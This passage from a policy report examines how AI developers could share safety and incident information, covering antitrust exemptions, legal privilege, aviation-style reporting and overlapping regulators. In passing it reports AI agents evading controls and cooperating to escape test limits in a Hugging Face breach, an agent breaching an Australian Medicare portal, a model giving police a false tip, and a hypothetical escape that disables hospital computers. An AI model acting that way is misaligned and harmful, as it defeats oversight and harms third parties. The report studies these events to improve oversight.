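A developer can still delay a model on its own. The subscribers who sued don't object to that, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Acting alone avoids the legal risk, but a company that slows down by itself may lose customers to those that don't.

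### The bill in Congress

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would protect both sharing and joint delays. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk, including weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, model theft and the loss of human control. It defines a risk as the potential for harm, so developers could discuss near misses as well as disasters. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, because OpenAI's agents had evaded its controls. It is less clear whether Claude's false tip to the police would qualify.

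A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any conduct serving another purpose was insubstantial. Recipients would need internal controls to stop their staff from using the information commercially. Developers planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand. They would not need its approval, but the department could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the risks overall.

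The bill's sharing provision expressly excludes price-fixing, market division and boycotts from protection. The bill has no matching list of exclusions for joint delays, although companies are more likely to disguise a cartel as a joint delay than as information sharing. They would still be required to act only for security, but a court might need years to determine their real purpose.

Political support for an antitrust exemption is uncertain. Senators secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but no exemption appears to have become law by early December. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI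 antitrust exemptions*). The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

Most of this opposition is to a coordinated slowdown, not to warnings about jailbreaks, so Congress might find it easier to pass the sharing provision alone.

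Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can also let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. The idea goes back to 1943, when the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited raisin sales to support prices. Under later rulings, the state must clearly authorise the restraint on competition and actively supervise it. Even if a governor approved a sharing group, state officials would still have to review its decisions, which would require people who understand frontier models.

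### Would a go-between solve the problem?

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers need a third party to pass on safety information because direct exchanges risk breaking antitrust law. The third party can help by deleting launch dates, customer names and costs from an incident report before rivals see it, and by keeping a record of what it passed on.

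The Frontier Model Forum already acts as a go-between, but its members are still cautious about antitrust. According to Just Security, its director, Meserole, testified that members took "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. That could explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly used the Forum to detect copying, while each decided by itself which accounts to block.

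The agencies have also become less willing to accept that an information exchange is lawful because a third party runs it. For years their health-care guidelines offered a safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages. To qualify, a survey had to be run by a third party and use data more than three months old from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023. That September the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a data company, over reports it compiled for competing meat processors.

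Those conditions would have suited AI developers poorly anyway. Developers could safely publish averages of old data, but a warning about a jailbreak may be useless after three months. A warning is lawful because its content is technical and its recipients are free to respond as they choose, regardless of who delivers it. An agreement to delay models would not become lawful just because an intermediary hosted the meeting.

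### When a report becomes evidence

Suppose an engineer writes to a rival company, "We saw this behaviour in May and restarted the tests." The message could help the rival prevent an accident, but it could also help a plaintiff prove that the engineer's employer knew about the danger. California is already suing OpenAI, so the legal risk isn't remote.

Several legal protections sound as if they would keep such a message private, but each has a large gap.

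| Protection | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer–client privilege | Confidential communications made to get legal advice | It doesn't cover the underlying facts, and sending the document to a rival usually ends it |
| Confidentiality agreement | What recipients may repeat | A court can still order them to produce the report |
| Freedom-of-information exemption | Some records held by government agencies | A plaintiff can demand the company's own copy |

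Legal privilege can be too narrow to protect a company's incident report. After a hacker stole Capital One's customer data in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a security firm's report on the breach, and the bank argued that the lawyers' role made the report privileged. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to give it to the plaintiffs, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

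A developer can sometimes share a privileged document without losing the privilege if the recipient has the same legal interest, such as a co-defendant. A general wish to make AI safer probably wouldn't be enough, so lawyers are likely to let engineers share the technical facts but remove any discussion of who was to blame. That protects the company but may remove the most useful lesson, such as the poor communication between OpenAI's teams before the Hugging Face breach.

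The Schiff–Banks bill would do little to keep a report that one developer sent to another from becoming evidence in an injury lawsuit. It would protect companies from antitrust claims, and its secrecy clause covers only what they send to the Justice Department about a joint delay.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A 2015 law gives stronger protection to companies that share information about ordinary cyberattacks. It turned the agencies' statement into an antitrust exemption. It also limits companies' liability for sharing, exempts what they send the government from freedom-of-information requests, and preserves their legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy. Regulators are restricted in how they can use the information. The liability protection covers only the act of sharing, so a company can still be sued over the breach itself.

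Congress has twice let this protection lapse. The law first expired on 30 September 2025, after ten years. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress revived it that November amid fears that the government was receiving less information about threats. It expired again on 30 January 2026, and four days later President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026 (Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). That extension also applied retroactively to the first lapse, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but a lawyer advising a company in October 2025 could not have known that it would.

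In September 2026 the House approved another extension of the law, to 11 December (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Even if that extension took full effect, by early December the law was within a week of expiring again.

The law also fits AI poorly. It covers *cyber threat indicators*, such as malicious code or a method of defeating a computer system's security, and measures to defend against them. Parts of a report on the Hugging Face breach would qualify, including the exposed credentials and the flaws in Artifactory. An explanation of why the agents had cooperated to escape their limits probably would not qualify. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison would not qualify either, because nobody has broken into a computer. Senator Schiff's office (2026) says that developers have no equivalent protection for sharing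 information about AI threats. This is largely right, but it overlooks the AI incident information that the law does cover.

### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation shows how a reporting system can protect people without hiding accidents. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

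The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. So the FAA paid NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. NASA understood aircraft and had no power to punish pilots.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees a hazard or makes a mistake sends NASA a report. At least two analysts read it, and they may call the reporter for more details. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. The staff then stamp the date on the part of the form with the reporter's name, return that part to the reporter, and keep no copy. They remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

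The stamped strip is valuable to the pilot. If the FAA later discovers the mistake by other means, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence as long as

- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the mistake or of learning about it
- the mistake was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

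NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA may not use the other reports to punish anyone.

NASA has received more than two million reports, and in recent years about 100,000 a year. The reports help reveal hazards, such as a confusing runway sign, but they can't be used to measure how often something happens. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times a year and report 10% of the cases. If the number falls to 800 but pilots now report 20%, NASA receives 160 reports instead of 100, even though pilots strayed less often. NASA also doesn't verify most reports, so they describe what people believed had happened.

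### Who could play NASA's part?

CAISI has the technical knowledge, but it is part of the department that forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, so developers might distrust it the way pilots distrusted the FAA. The Frontier Model Forum has no such power, but a developer's competitors run it.

An independent non-profit looks more promising. American airlines pool flight data and staff reports through a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit that manages research centres for the government. Each airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing a named competitor's data. This is a closer model for AI companies than NASA's system, which takes reports from individuals. A similar body for AI would need public money to stay independent of the developers, and a law protecting its files from lawsuits.

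Removing names hides a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others much better than it hides one AI developer among six. The body could make a report harder to trace by waiting to share it until it had similar reports from two companies. It could also accept reports directly from employees, as NASA does in aviation. That would help when a company's managers don't want to report, but employees would need protection from confidentiality clauses in their contracts.

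Aviation's exclusions would need changes too. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers may appear to have committed a crime that nobody at the developer intended. Excluding every apparent crime would keep out some of the most important reports, so it would make more sense to exclude only crimes that a person committed or knowingly allowed. The five-year rule also makes little sense for a company running millions of agents. A limit on repeated reports of the same unrepaired fault would be fairer.

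### Would immunity let developers off?

Freeing AI developers from penalties could weaken their incentive to be careful much more than it does for pilots. Pilots risk their own lives if they are careless, whereas AI systems would mostly hurt people other than their developers.

Aviation limits this danger by ending immunity when there is an accident. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in 2026 would do nearly the reverse, according to Fortune (2026), by shielding frontier developers from liability when their models cause death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill, saying that such laws need to ensure accountability. Fortune mentions no requirement that developers must have warned each other of the danger in time to qualify for the shield.

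Ball's proposal would require more of developers in return for legal protection. Developers could choose oversight by private bodies that the government had authorised, and developers that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. This would give companies a reason to accept inspections. But someone hurt by an AI-assisted attack could lose the right to sue the developer, even if better safeguards would have prevented the attack.

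Victims would lose less if the law protected only the report and left the event open to lawsuits. American hospitals have had a similar arrangement since 2005. They can send confidential analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those analyses in court, but patients can still obtain their medical records and sue. An AI developer could likewise send its rivals a frank account of a break-in without creating new evidence against itself, and victims could still obtain the original logs. The law would have to require developers to preserve those logs. Otherwise, a company could put the only full account of an accident in the protected report, where courts couldn't see it.

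## How do industry bodies and governments fit together?

Nine irrigation associations in the northern Philippines draw water through one dam. Each association digs and guards its own canals, but floods wash the dam away, in some years more than once, and no single association has enough workers to keep rebuilding it. So the nine formed a federation that organises the rebuilding and shares out the labour, but leaves the canals to the associations.

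In what Ostrom called nested enterprises, the smallest body that can do a job does it, and a larger body takes on what the smaller ones can't manage, such as building a dam, enforcing a penalty or monitoring a whole river. Problems and lessons also pass between the levels through established channels. If an American nuclear plant ignored INPO's inspectors, INPO could take the case to the regulator. If a plant had an accident, INPO sent the lesson to the others.

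Bodies that merely coexist lack these routes. Each collects its own reports and writes its own standards, and none is responsible for what the others miss. Some overlap is useful, because a second monitor may catch a fault the first missed. Of all the principles in Cox and colleagues' review, nesting had the weakest link with success, so AI developers could probably manage without neatly nested bodies, but the lack of a route for urgent warnings is a more serious problem.

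### The layers in December 2026

| Layer | What it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teams inside companies | Find incidents and repair models | A view of other companies |
| Pairs of developers | Test each other's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | A standing agreement |
| Frontier Model Forum | Passes warnings among its members | A category for accidents, and published penalties |
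| SAFA (planned) | Would set rules for incident reports and audits | A public launch and legal powers |
| US states | California requires incident reports; New York and Illinois will from January 2027 | A duty to inform other developers |
| CAISI | Tests frontier models for the federal government | Power to make developers take part |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy and is designing a reporting system | A statute behind its demands |
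| EU's AI Office | Receives reports of serious incidents and investigates them | A duty to pass lessons on to the industry |
| International efforts | Produce principles and pledges | Enforcement, and a channel for warnings |

Companies know the most about their own incidents and governments have nearly all the power to punish, so it makes sense to leave the first response to the company. In October, three federal agencies published demanding practices for that response. Hoefer lists preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before the system runs again. OpenAI did much less on 4 July, when its staff restarted the tests without knowing about the agents' message board.

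### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, is mostly about this company layer. It starts from the idea that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

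Mascellino describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

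All four layers belong to one company or report to its board, so they don't form a nested system. The accord provides no way to tell other developers when the auditor finds a fault they probably share. The closest thing is the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards.

The signatories disagreed about what should come next. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Zuckerberg also called it a start, according to Duball. Trump compared it to a constitution but announced no means of enforcing it.

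Several developers made similar promises under President Biden. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) were meant to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Three years later, Congress had passed no such regulations, and the companies were making new promises to a different president.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The name follows his order, signed on the day of the accord, that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

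Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House's AI task force and leads it with Emil Michael, the defence under-secretary, Scott Kupor, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counting from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027.

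Within the Force, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord, according to Stan, while Michael designs the reporting system. The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to assess AI risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last would cover an agent that escapes from a test.

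A task force with a 120-day deadline can design a reporting system, but another body may have to run it. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. That could give SAFA the government link it lacks, though not the legal powers of FINRA, the brokers' regulator.

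### One accident, seven notices

Suppose in mid-January 2027 a developer's agents escape from a test and shut down computers at a hospital in Sacramento and another in Lyon. A patient in Sacramento is seriously injured. By the time the developer discovers this, the agents have stopped and the immediate danger has passed.

| Layer | First notices expected | Could another developer learn of it here? |
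|---|---|---|
| Team inside the company | None | No |
| Another developer, or the firm that built the test | None | Only if someone chooses to tell it |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Only if the developer volunteers, and only members |
| SAFA | None unless it has launched | No |
| California | 1 | Not until an anonymised yearly summary |
| New York and Illinois | 2, if their laws cover harm in other places | Perhaps from New York's yearly report |
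| CAISI and other federal agencies | None, though a voluntary channel exists | Only if officials pass it on |
| Super Intelligence Force | 3: to the government, the hospitals and the public | Yes, from the public notice |
| EU's AI Office | 1 | Only if officials pass it on |
| International efforts | None | No |

The developer would owe four reports by law and three more because the White House has demanded them. None of the seven is addressed to another developer. The public notice is the only one a rival could expect to read promptly, but no federal statute requires it, and it might leave out the details an engineer needs.

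The real breach at Hugging Face produced fewer official reports, because it fell below California's threshold, the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and the Force didn't exist. Fischer and Presta say the AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. Unlike Herbosch, they doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach, because it caused no death, injury or serious property damage, and the European Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count isn't binding.

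Other developers learned about the breach from the two companies' announcements, without help from any regulator. OpenAI also published a technical report and let METR carry out an outside investigation. These accounts were useful, but OpenAI decided how much access to give and what to publish.

A lesson can get lost at each layer it passes through. Suppose the team that ran the test tells the company's reporting staff, who tell a regulator, who tells a contact at a rival, who tells the rival's own testers. If each of these four handovers has a 70% chance of working, the lesson arrives 24% of the time. Without the regulator there are three handovers, and it arrives 34% of the time. Both routes start with a handover inside the company, which is the one that failed at OpenAI, so better communication inside companies would help either way.

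### Duplicated work and missing links

The clearest duplication is among the states. According to Fischer and Presta, Illinois and New York use essentially California's definition of an incident but allow only 72 hours for a report. A company that operates in all three states will have to establish the main facts within three days, so California's longer deadline will give it little extra time. A shared form sent to each state would save work without weakening any of the laws.

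It is harder to judge whether federal efforts duplicate each other. Michael's reporting system and the agencies' voluntary channel could both receive reports of the same escape. But Michael's system is also meant to cover jailbreaks, which the agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out, so merging the two carelessly could lose coverage of jailbreaks.

Too many bodies may also write standards. The six signatories promised to develop them together, SAFA would write its own, and the Frontier Model Forum already publishes guidance and a scale for rating jailbreaks. If one body treats an agent's unauthorised internet access as an incident and another treats it as a near miss, a developer that belongs to both could share the event under one set of rules and withhold it under the other.

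GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of serious incidents, check that developers have fixed the faults, and ensure that the rest of the industry learns the lessons. INPO does much of this for nuclear plants. No organization has this job in AI, although the AI Office, CAISI and SAFA could each do part of it.

Developers also lack an agreed contact in many of the countries where their models can do harm. When one of OpenAI's agents breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A list of the right official to contact in each country would cost almost nothing and could be the easiest of these links to set up.

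Some dangerous events don't involve a frontier developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe work at the University of Toronto showing that open AI models, which anyone can download, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's original developer might never hear about it. The person running the model would have the evidence but no reason to report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting to cover open models and AI agents as well.

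### Does government make companies share more or less?

One view is that self-regulation works only if someone can punish companies that ignore it, as the NRC could punish nuclear operators. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The Trump administration has opposed new regulation but embraced legal liability as a way to enforce safety, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to give AI companies a liability shield, saying, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility."

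Liability may be a weaker threat than it sounds. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI agent breaks in by itself, it is hard to identify anyone who intended it to. Victims can still sue under other laws, but those lawsuits are slow.

The opposite view is that companies share less when the government can see what they share, and that the ban on Claude Fable 5 gave them a good reason to hold back.

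Which effect is stronger depends on whether a company would lose more by reporting an incident or by hiding it. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, half of it from one model, and thinks a frank report has a 2% chance of leading to a 19-day ban like Fable 5's. The ban would cost it about $520 million, so reporting has an expected cost of about $10 million. If officials catch one hidden incident in three, hiding has an expected cost of at most $333,000 in California and $200 million in the EU. A company that considered only money would report the incident under the EU penalty but hide it under California's.

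Officials can change this calculation by raising the penalty for hiding or by making it clear that a prompt report will not by itself lead to a ban. The Force tried something like the second approach in November, when it advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, according to Emergent. But that advice doesn't stop private lawsuits, and a company that reports near the end of the period can't be sure what an agency will do once it is over.

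Both views can be right if one body receives the reports and another punishes. In aviation, NASA receives the reports and the FAA punishes. The Force combines the two roles, because one of its leaders runs an agency that can take companies to court and another is designing the system through which companies are supposed to report their own safety problems.

### The bills in Congress

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues described in Transformer on 4 December 2026 would give the government a much stronger backstop, a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

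Such a regulator would resemble the NRC more closely than anything in the table of layers does. It could also make SAFA more credible, because a company that ignored SAFA would risk trouble with an agency able to stop a release. But other developers wouldn't learn what was wrong with a model just because the regulator blocked it. Developers might also be reluctant to confide in another office of the department that issued the order against Fable 5. Unless the law separated the regulator from whoever receives voluntary reports, it could reduce information sharing even as it strengthened enforcement.

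Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. That would be a more modest law than the MONITOR Act, which would require each model to be approved in advance. Thallam blames the recent test failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. This explanation fits Anthropic's misconfigured tests better than the Hugging Face breach, where the agents worked around OpenAI's restrictions. Still, if most failures have ordinary causes, telling other developers about them quickly may prevent more harm than approving each model in advance.

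None of this is close to becoming law. In September, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, called consensus "elusive", as Duball reported. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### International proposals and the missing Chinese channel

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement between governments called the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The part on disclosure could help most with sharing safety information, for example if each government named an office to receive urgent reports from foreign developers. Australia belongs to the G20, so an agreement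 like that would have given OpenAI an Australian office to contact instead of a public inbox.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December that companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. Such principles can show that companies agree on aims, but an engineer with an urgent warning needs to know whom to call.

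No known channel lets Chinese and American developers exchange safety information. The Forum's listed members, SAFA's organisers and the accord's signatories are all American. The closest a Chinese company has come to joining them was in May 2024, when Zhipu AI and 15 other companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure and limit severe risks. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists no Chinese company among them.

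There are good reasons to be cautious about sharing with Chinese developers. American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, export controls limit what American companies may send, and a warning can reveal what a model can do. But a flaw in software that every developer uses can let agents escape in China as easily as in America, and describing it reveals little about anyone's model. A channel could start with accidents of this kind and leave out jailbreaks and test results. According to Daws, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, includes dialogue with China among his priorities for the Force.

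The EU's AI Act creates a partial link between Chinese and American developers. It applies to companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based, so a Chinese developer with a sufficiently advanced model on the European market has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, just as OpenAI does. The AI Office could therefore learn that a Chinese and an American company had suffered the same kind of accident before either company knew about the other's, but European law doesn't require it to tell them.
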